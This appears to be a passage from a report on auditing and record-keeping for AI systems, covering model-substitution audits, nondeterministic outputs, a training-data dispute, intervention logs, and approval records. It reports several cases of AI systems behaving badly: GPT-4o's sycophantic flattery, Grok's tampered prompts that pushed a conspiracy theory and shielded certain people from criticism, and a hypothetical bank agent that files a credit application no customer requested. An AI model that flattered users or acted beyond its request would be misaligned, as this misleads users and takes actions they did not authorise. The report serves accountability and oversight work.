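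Anthropic also had trouble tracing complaints to their causes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the routing fault much worse, but staff did not immediately connect the two. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A customer's request ID and timestamp would have helped only if Anthropic had also recorded which server handled the request and what that server was running.

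### Testing a model from outside

An outsider who doubts a provider's records can try to identify the model from its answers. Outside auditors usually see only a fixed interface and cannot control sampling or access internal logs, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models often gave their family name correctly but gave reliable technical details less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make one model identify itself as another. They then trained text classifiers to distinguish original models from quantised copies. The classifiers were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, although the same method had distinguished between different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. A dishonest host can also recognise well-known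 test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested eight models on each of three services. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends carefully chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations of model and service, the closest match was not the advertised model. For example, two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

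In trials where the researchers knew the true model, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. If one service in ten substituted models, LLMmap would correctly flag 95 of every 1,000 services tested and wrongly flag 27, so about 78% of its flags would be correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match as supporting evidence rather than proof. Some mismatches were also not downgrades. For example, one service's GPT-5-mini most resembled the larger GPT-5.

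A correct match can also give false reassurance. All three services passed the test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through these services. The researchers suspect that the services used the real model but limited its reasoning to save money. If so, the test identified the model correctly but missed a change in its configuration.

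Mei and colleagues tackled a harder problem, in which a host secretly sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Their auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each returned answer is to it. For a token with probability *p*, the surprise is −log *p*. The auditor adds up the surprise over the whole answer, subtracts the amount expected from the advertised model, and divides by the standard deviation:

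z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest host may use a temperature the auditor doesn't know, which would shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore chooses the temperature that brings the total of the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the count exceeds a threshold, the auditor flags the host. The researchers simulated honest hosts with many different settings to set the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

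The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of 26 apparently honest hosts. The researchers then simulated hosts that replaced 10% of answers, and the results depended heavily on the replacement. These are the detection rates with 200 requests when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B:

| Replacement model | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 73% | 100% |
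| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The test costs less than 16 cents in fees, but it works only if the auditor has the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude. It can also mistake a different configuration for a different model. One host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of their simulations, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own service rose to 27%.

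Any such test would come months too late for the mortgage complaint. It would estimate what the host serves on the day of the test, and the host may have changed models since the customer's conversation. Even if the bank could show that the host was replacing 10% of answers at the time, that would not establish whether the customer's answer was one of them.

### Which training data shaped an answer?

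A version record can identify the weights that produced an answer, but not the training examples behind it. If BankGPT's bad advice resembled an old customer-service transcript in its fine-tuning data, the bank could remove the transcript, fine-tune the model again and compare the answers. It could not do this for the base model, because the provider holds the original training data and repeating the training would be far too expensive.

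This gap mattered in a dispute over a famous mathematical problem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds, a result known as blowup. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems. On 15 August they had found blowup in the simpler Euler equations by applying a smooth outside force to the fluid. They had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

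Buckmaster was suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof also used a force. The approach came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and he knew of almost nobody else using it. OpenAI had also started its project after hearing rumours that he believes were about his own work. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the Codex sessions and got no answer. He does not claim to know that it did, and has called for an independent investigation.

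OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company says it accessed no specific user data, the proofs differ significantly, and its own Euler result used no outside force. It gave different groups of agents each official version of the Navier–Stokes problem, including those its forced proof settled, which could innocently explain the similarity. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live web access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

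Most of these denials concern what people and agents looked at during the project. OpenAI wrote about training that "de-identified data derived from their usage" was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the pair's earlier work, which lasted most of a year, so the two statements may be compatible. Outsiders cannot check either one.

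Records could narrow the dispute. OpenAI offered to show the pair all its prompts, which could reveal whether a person had suggested the pair's method to the agents. To examine the training, an investigator would need a dated list of the data used to train each model version. OpenAI moved its agents to a further trained model partway through the project. That model's training had begun on 28 August, after the pair's breakthrough, so the dates alone do not rule out that their drafts were in the training data. Removing users' names from the data protects their privacy but makes it harder to find one person's sessions, although a search for distinctive passages might still find them.

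Finding a draft in the training data would prove that OpenAI had used it, but not that the draft had helped with the proof. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the draft and see whether the agents still found the proof. Statistical methods require less computation, but they only approximate the effect of a training example. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks what AI companies mean when they say they use customers' data "to improve model performance", and whether a customer's partial solution could help someone else finish first. Even a full list of the training data would omit the rumours, which by OpenAI's account helped inspire the project.

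## Can a recorded output be produced again?

Suppose the mortgage bank has saved the exact weights, the full assembled input and every setting. An investigator who loads the model and enters the customer's conversation may still not get the same bad advice.

Some of this variation is deliberate, because the serving software normally picks each token at random from the most likely ones. But the same input often gives different text even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the token the model scores highest and the text should be identical every time. Anthropic warns developers in its documentation that results vary somewhat even at this setting.

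### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives an extreme example in which eight numbers have 102 different totals depending on the order.

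Thinking Machines Lab found that the changing order is rarely due to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, doing thousands of calculations at once and adding up the results as they finish. This is a common explanation, but when the lab's researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

The usual cause is batching. A server saves time by processing several customers' requests together, and its software chooses the fastest way to divide up each sum for that number of requests. With many requests, each processor core can do whole sums by itself, but with few, the software may split a long sum between several cores and then combine the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. It does not seem to depend on what the other customers wrote.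 In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) varied the neighbouring requests and found that their content had no effect.

The resulting differences in the scores are tiny, and the highest-scoring token usually stays the same. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and everything after it may change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this particularly affects reasoning models, because an early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

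Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. Both are true, but in a conversation about mortgages, the two almost equally likely words might be "fixed" and "variable".

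Load can also change whether an answer is right. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems run through SGLang, a widely used serving program.

Switching to another serving program can have a larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the weights, settings and hardware the same and processed one request at a time. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of the same maths problems with the reference software and 61.9% with a program called Ollama. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. Part of the variation came from the programs' default settings rather than rounding. Pape and colleagues also surveyed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which serving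 software they used.

### Four aims that need different records

People who want to "reproduce" an output may have any of four aims, and a record that is enough for one may be useless for another.

| Aim | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Keep the original output | The text itself, with its time, request number and hash |
| Replay the run exactly | The weights, full input, settings and random seed, plus details of the hardware, software and batching |
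| Resample, to estimate how often a behaviour occurs | The weights or continued access to the same version, the full input, the settings, and a written rule for what counts as the behaviour |
| Check that a stated model plausibly produced the text | The input, the output, and the stated weights and settings; for the strongest tests, also the seed or a stored fingerprint of the model's internal calculations |

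Saving the output is by far the cheapest way to preserve it, and the only way that does not require the model. A bank that saved only prompts, expecting to regenerate the answers later, might never recover what the customer read.

An exact replay lets engineers examine the calculation behind that answer. It can also reproduce a server fault, such as the compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025, if they use the same faulty compiler. But it produces only the answer the bank already has. The bank has to resample to find out whether the bad advice was extremely rare or would be given to one customer in twenty.

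### What exact replay costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU programs, known as kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order for any batch size. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 after some improvement.

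SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, have since added such modes, but they can be slow. *CoRun (2026)* found that batch-invariant kernels reduced the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. *LLM-42 (2026)* reports that a single request for a repeatable answer can cut the whole batch's output by 56%, because every request in it has to use the slower kernels.

The slowdown from making outputs reproducible is shrinking. The system that Xin and colleagues presented in November 2026 keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes in advance the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. After tuning for each load, it took 4% to 17% longer per token than ordinary serving, whereas the built-in modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Those figures cover two models, and the operator has to supply batch-invariant kernels.

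A "deterministic" mode does not guarantee exact replay. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes in vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, splitting long prompts differently and reusing earlier calculations. With a Llama model, three of the four setups gave identical scores throughout. With a Gemma model, all four gave some different scores in every kind of test. Different scores do not always change the text, but a bank that relies on such a mode should test it on its own model. Qin and colleagues also built a serving program with a computer-checked proof of repeatability. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

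Cankaya suggests leaving the server at full speed and recording whatever determined the order of the sums:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, at the numerical precision in use
- how the operator divided the model between GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

When these were held constant, unmodified serving software gave exactly the same results on different GPUs of the same type. Recording the batch size adds only one number per step to the log, but servers that process some prompts while generating answers to others must also log the lengths of those requests. The method fails for kernels that add results in the order they finish. Cankaya found such kernels only in the software for some compressed models.

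This looks like the best option for an operator that cannot accept slower serving. But if a provider hosts the model, only the provider can log these details. In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers set a seed, and said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and the back-end fingerprint all matched. Microsoft warns that some variation is common even then. Customers may also be losing these controls. In a user forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that OpenAI has marked the seed setting as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one. A software vendor's support note, *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects any temperature other than the default.

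Engineers can replay training too. *ReplayAudit (2026)* describes a system that keeps sealed records of fine-tuning so that an auditor can repeat selected steps. The system reproduced all 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The repeatable arithmetic made each step about 9% to 11% slower. With such records, the bank could show that BankGPT's fine-tuned weights came from the transcripts and policies it had listed.

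### When reruns don't show the behaviour

Suppose BankGPT gives the bad advice once in every 1,000 times it receives this conversation. Each rerun then has a 0.999 chance of not producing it, so an investigator who reruns the conversation 1,000 times has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of never seeing it.

The table also shows the highest rate that is still plausible after a run of failures, calculated in the same way as for the bank's 300 validation questions.

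| Reruns without the behaviour | Chance of this if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 300 | 74% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

If a bank reran a customer's conversation 300 times without seeing the bad advice the customer reported, it could not fairly conclude that the customer had made it up. The failure may be rare, and complaints tend to come from the few people who saw it.

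These figures assume that the reruns are independent, and an investigator can easily violate that assumption by mistake. At zero temperature on an otherwise idle test server, the batch size never changes and the model repeats nearly the same calculation, so a thousand identical answers provide little more evidence than one. The reruns should use the same temperature as the customer's conversation, a new seed each time and a realistic range of batch sizes.

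The limit also applies only to the configuration that the investigator ran, so it does not rule out a fault in the original server. (Rerunning the conversation with template 14 in place of template 15 would address a separate question, whether the template caused the advice.)

### Checking a text against a stated model

Sometimes people dispute whether the recorded model generated the recorded text. An exact replay could support the record, but few servers keep the details needed for one. Several research groups have therefore developed checks that allow for rounding differences.

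Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, take advantage of the way serving software usually makes its random choices. It uses the seed to generate a random number for every possible token, adds that number (scaled by the temperature) to the token's score, and picks the highest total. A checker with the same weights, settings and seed can repeat this for each position in the recorded text:

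gap = highest total − total for the recorded token

The gap is zero if the checker would have picked the same token. More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest, and where they differed the gap was usually small. A different model or setting produces more and larger gaps. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

This test needed only 300 tokens of output to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes, such as less precise storage of the model's working memory, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one model, the test could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the researchers allowed for differences between types of GPU.

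A second test needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy. The provider stores a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations while the model writes. The fingerprints took up less than half a byte per token when provider and checker used the same hardware, and up to 30 bytes in the hardest case. Checking takes fairly little compute with either test, because a model can read a finished text several times faster than it can write one.

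Cryptographic proofs can verify a calculation with no tolerance for error but are still impractical for whole answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, plus 23 days of preparation.

Like Mei and colleagues' audit, both of these tests require access to the weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit closed models. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which works much like a hash. An auditor then sends requests that look like any other customer's, and the provider must prove that its answers stay close to what the committed model would calculate. The proof does not reveal the weights, and the audit slows the service by only about 1% because the auditor checks few requests.

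Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, since cheating on fewer would save it little money. In their example, the proof exposes only 1% of the dishonest answers. Each audited request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the provider, so the auditor must audit about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of catching it.

An audit of this kind can show that a provider is generally honest, but the mortgage complaint concerns one answer. Karvonen and colleagues' seed-based test has a similar weakness. A slightly wrong configuration often produces the same token as the right one more than 95% of the time, so a reply of 100 tokens is too short for a reliable result.

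The fingerprint test can work on a short reply, but it does not prove that the model generated those words. A dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and store the resulting fingerprints, which would match perfectly. None of these checks shows that the recorded prompt is genuine, either. If someone had altered the prompt and regenerated the answer to match, the new pair would pass, so the bank still needs evidence from the time of the conversation, such as a hash in a tamper-evident log.

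### When the model has retired

Replay, resampling and checking all require that the model's weights still exist, and a 25-year mortgage lasts far longer than providers usually keep a model on sale.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

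Anthropic's promise makes a later investigation possible but gives customers no right to one. *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access when a model retires, and says only that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again. The promise does not mention the serving software, which an exact replay would also need, or customers' fine-tuned versions. It also gives no protection if Anthropic goes out of business.

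OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the dates on which the company will shut down models. On 2 June 2026, for example, OpenAI notified developers that it would remove older image models on 1 December. Customers lose access on the shutdown date, even if OpenAI keeps the weights. A bank with an open complaint should therefore resample the disputed conversation before that date and save the results. For later complaints, it could negotiate a contract that requires the provider to keep the model and its serving software for a set number of years and to rerun conversations on request.

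If the weights are public, the bank can store them itself. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The bank would also need the serving software and the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens.

The original type of GPU may be hard to find by then, but software on an ordinary processor can imitate its rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) exactly reproduced the results of matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's computation, from three generations of Nvidia GPU. Cankaya did the same for the main components of a small Qwen model. Cankaya's emulator does not yet handle models that send each token through only some of their weights, as most leading models do.

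## How should changes, overrides and approvals be recorded?

If the bank has kept the old model, it can test template 14 against template 15. The test will not show who replaced one template with the other, who approved the change or why, so someone has to record those facts when the change is made.

An intervention is a deliberate act by a person or a control system that changes what an AI system does. Interventions differ in how long they last and who carries them out:

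- Lasting changes stay in force until someone reverses them. They include fine-tuning, system-prompt edits, filter updates and rollbacks, which return the system to an earlier version.
- Interventions during a run affect one conversation, and software usually makes them. A filter may block an answer, or the service may reroute a request to another model. Some software inserts reminders, which repeat a rule to the model partway through a long conversation, often without the user seeing them. Operators can also steer a model by strengthening or weakening patterns in its internal calculations while it writes.
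- Human acts are decisions about a particular output or release. A person approves it, edits it, overrides it, or notices a problem and decides not to act.

The same seven fields work for all of them. Here is how the bank might fill them in for one intervention of each kind:

| Field | An engineer installs template 15 | A filter blocks a draft answer | A loan officer overrides BankGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
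| State before and after | The full text of both templates | The blocked draft and the message the customer got instead | BankGPT's recommendation and the officer's decision |
| Author | The engineer | The filter, with its version | The officer |
| Authoriser | The product owner | Whoever approved that version of the filter | The manager who gave officers this power |
| Reason | To shorten the answers | The rule that the draft matched | A recent pay rise that BankGPT did not know about |
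| Scope | All web customers | One answer | One application |
| Start and end | 3 March, 14:10 UTC, until the next template | The time of the block | The time of the decision, and of any reversal |
| Evidence reviewed | All the test answers, including the bad ones | The filter's score | The customer's payslips |

The Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rule for automated data already requires a record of the original entry, the person responsible for the change, the date and the reason. The scope of a change and who authorised it matter more at the bank than in a laboratory, because one edit can change thousands of conversations.

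An approval should identify the exact text that the product owner saw, preferably by its hash. Otherwise, the engineer could alter the template afterwards and still appear to have permission. A rollback record should fully describe the resulting state. If the bank restores template 14 after the catalogue and the model have both changed, it creates a combination that has never run before, so "rolled back" would be a misleading description.

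A decision not to act is the hardest to record, because nothing in the system changes. If an employee reads a warning about unsuitable advice and leaves BankGPT running, the software has no event to log. The bank could keep each warning open until someone enters a decision, and require a reason if that decision is "no action".

### Approvals as events

Most of these fields have a place in the framework that Ojewale and colleagues propose. It follows a model from pretraining through the choice of a base model, adaptation, deployment and daily operation. At each stage software reports technical events, such as *ServingConfigChanged* for a new prompt template or *GuardrailTriggered* for a block. People enter their decisions into the same sequence as events of three types:

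- An *Approval* authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or a wider release.
- A *RiskWaiver* permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or purpose.
- An *Attestation* is a statement that something is true, for example that a licence covers the training data.

Each record of a change, override or approval includes who made the decision, why, what it applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents such as test reports.

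Recording an approval as an event with its own timestamp lets an investigator check whether it came before the release. A box marked "approved" on the deployment form is weaker evidence, because somebody could tick it a week late. An organisation can also require that no deployment counts as complete without an approval that covers it.

Waivers should have their own record type because emergencies are common. Suppose an engineer has to fix BankGPT while the product owner is asleep. A waiver valid for 24 hours lets the engineer act openly and sets a deadline for proper approval. Without one, the fix would look like misconduct, or someone would be tempted to backdate the approval.

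The framework has an event for blocks during a run, but none for rerouting, inserted reminders or steering, so the bank would have to define those events itself. Each event also has only one field for the actor, so the engineer and the product owner would appear in separate events. An investigator can connect these only if both have the same identifier.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the idea is practical. One part attaches to common training software and records each training run. Another runs in a web server and records a hash of every request and response. A command-line tool prompts people for the details of an approval, waiver or attestation. All three write to one hash-chained file, and another function checks the chain.

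This shows that one ledger can record both technical events and human decisions without much new code. The paper reports no trial in a working organisation, no study of auditors using the ledger and no measurement of how much it slows a system down. When the paper returns to the BankGPT case, it describes what investigators could look up. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future field experiments to test whether an audit trail changes how people behave. The paper also describes no check that the person typing an approval is the owner whose name they enter.

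One weak entry in the sample ledger registers a public dataset of film reviews with the version "latest" and the licence "unknown". The entry is tamper-evident, but nobody could tell from it which version of the dataset the team had. Making the software refuse such values would be an easy improvement.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users' posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog.

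xAI published an explanation late the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody had modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation. IT-Online quotes the company as saying that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and it said that this process "was circumvented". As Neowin (2025) noted, it did not disclose who was responsible. It did not publish the added text either, or say when it had removed it. Even the start time is slightly uncertain, because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time, while California was on daylight time in May. Recording times in UTC avoids this problem.

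Outsiders could establish what Grok had done but not why. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that a New York Times journalist first documented the replies and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed the pattern. X then appears to have deleted the replies. Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but this is weak evidence of the cause because chatbots can make up such explanations.

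It was the second such incident in three months. In February, users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Users could find the line because they could read the prompt at the time.

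After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

An incident on 7 July soon tested the first two promises. An update to other code fed outdated instructions into Grok, which then posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI quoted some of the instructions it blamed, but Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the quoted sentences was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. xAI was updating that history by hand, and he suggests updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

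That is the right remedy for a prompt history that falls out of date, but it would cover only changes to prompts. The July instructions arrived through a code update, which a review of prompt edits might have missed. The Decoder also describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or some other control might explain the difference, and a public history of prompts would include neither.

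### The GPT-4o update and its rollback

OpenAI approved an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, without breaking any rules. It withdrew the update within days because it had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. ChatGPT flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's first explanation was short, and Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, recalls having called it "relatively thin". He compares the second to a good report on a service outage. That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives this timeline:

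| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Edited the system prompt late at night to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

A user that week could have had the old model, the new one, or the new one with the emergency prompt, depending on the hour. The rollback also reached users at different times. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 29 April that it was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones. A small group had also tried the new model before its release in an A/B test, which gives users different versions and compares the results. To find out which version gave someone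 harmful advice, an investigator would need a record for that conversation as well as the release dates.

According to the account, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. If the approval record had listed only the favourable results, a later reader would have concluded that nobody could have known about the problem. Approval records should therefore include objections and the reasons for overruling them.

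OpenAI was less certain about the cause. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Approving each change separately does not replace approving the combination.

The two companies disclosed very different amounts:

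| Field | xAI on Grok, May 2025 | OpenAI on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| State before and after | The kind of instruction, without its text | The kinds of training change, without version identifiers |
| Author | Not named | Not named |
| Authoriser | None, since someone bypassed the review | "We" |
| Reason | Not given | To make better use of feedback, memory and newer data |
| Scope | The Grok bot on X | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
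| Start and end | Start only | Both |
| Evidence reviewed | Not given | Tests, user ratings and testers' doubts |

Outsiders had to take almost all of OpenAI's account on trust because they could see the flattery but not the test results or the testers' comments. The company admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes contained too little information.

OpenAI promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to block a launch based on human impressions even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, possibly run a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. The promise of explicit approval would create the kind of approval event that Ojewale and colleagues want, but OpenAI did not promise to show those approvals to anyone outside the company.

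### A recorder for who was in control

Carmakers face a simpler version of the same problem. If a car that can drive itself on a motorway crashes, investigators first need to know whether the car or the driver was in control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed, at up to 130 km/h, without further input from the driver. It requires every car with such a system to have a device that records handovers between the system and the driver.

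The recorder logs each time the system switches on or off. If the driver switched it off, the entry specifies whether they used the dedicated control, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake. The recorder also logs each request for the driver to take over and the reason for it, such as a fault or an unbuckled seat belt. It also records any reduction or suppression of the driver's input, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, severe failures, and the *minimum risk manoeuvre* that the car performs if the driver does not respond.

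Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second. Investigators must be able to identify the software version in use. If several entries share a timestamp, their order must still be clear. The data must survive a crash, be protected against tampering and be readable through a standard port. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first. A note in the regulation mentions a proposed capacity of 2,500 entries, which would cover about six months of driving.

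The recorder can be this small because its designers gave it a narrow purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a UN working party agreed that it was mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the system was in control. Others may use the data to decide liability, but that was not the primary goal.

Such a short record cannot place a late handover precisely on the road, because its times may be off by a second, and a car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres in that time. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules the UN adopted in June 2026 for fully driverless vehicles also require a recorder. UN guidance from April 2026 recommends adding continuous data on the vehicle's movements and sensors around a collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

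Suppose the bank decides that a loan officer must approve each of BankGPT's product recommendations before the customer sees it. Most of the car's entries have an equivalent:

| In the car | At the bank |
|---|---|
| The system switches on or off | BankGPT starts or stops drafting for a customer |
| The system asks the driver to take over, with a reason | BankGPT refers the case to an officer, with a reason |
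| The driver is unavailable | No officer opens the draft within the time allowed |
| The driver overrides the system | The officer edits or rejects the draft, and the log keeps both versions |
| The system suppresses the driver's input | A filter removes something that the officer wrote |
| The car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre | BankGPT sends a holding message without any advice |
| The software version | The full configuration behind the draft |

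The bank should also record exactly what was on the officer's screen. An officer who saw only the final recommendation could not have noticed that BankGPT had misread the customer's income.

### Why a click does not prove review

The comparison with the car does not hold for approvals. The car's recorder logs a physical act, braking, by which the driver takes over part of the driving. An officer who clicks "approve" gives permission, but the click is the same whether the officer studied the draft for ten minutes or never read it.

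Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital case where this could matter. An assistant called NoteAssist drafts visit summaries and follow-up care plans, and the hospital expects clinicians to review and edit every draft. Months later, the hospital's safety office finds delays in following up abnormal test results, often where a clinician had used NoteAssist. The investigators want to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits, which they cannot learn from the written policy.

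Even that figure is ambiguous, because an officer who approved all 50 drafts in a batch unchanged may have been careless or may have read every word. If 2% of BankGPT's drafts contain a mistake, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 98% unchanged and would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding nothing to correct in a batch of 50.

The time an officer takes to approve a draft is better evidence that they did not read it than that they did. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word draft takes about 100 seconds to read, so an approval after five seconds is strong evidence that the officer did not read it all. An approval after ten minutes proves little, because the officer may have been on the phone. It is better evidence of engagement if the officer made a correction or looked at the customer's payslips before deciding. A compulsory comment box would probably add less, since busy people soon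 learn to paste the same sentence into it.

The bank could test its officers by planting drafts with known mistakes among the real ones and having the software stop the planted drafts from reaching customers. An officer who catches 18 out of 20 is evidently reading the drafts. That result is evidence of the officer's habits, but it cannot show whether they read the draft in dispute.

The log should also include how many drafts were waiting and how quickly the bank expected officers to clear them. If the target allowed 40 seconds for a draft that takes 100 seconds to read, officers could not have met it while reviewing the drafts properly, and the investigator should ask who set the target.

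## What must be recorded when an AI system acts through tools?

When BankGPT only writes recommendations, a loan officer decides whether to approve each one. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps. Its tool calls can send an email, move money or delete a file before anyone has checked them.

Suppose the bank gives BankGPT access to its lending software. A customer asks whether they could afford a larger mortgage. BankGPT looks up their payslips, reads a note it saved about the customer in March, and passes the calculation to a second AI system, known as a sub-agent. BankGPT then submits an application, which sets off a credit check, even though the customer only wanted an estimate.

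This run is harder to reconstruct than a single answer:

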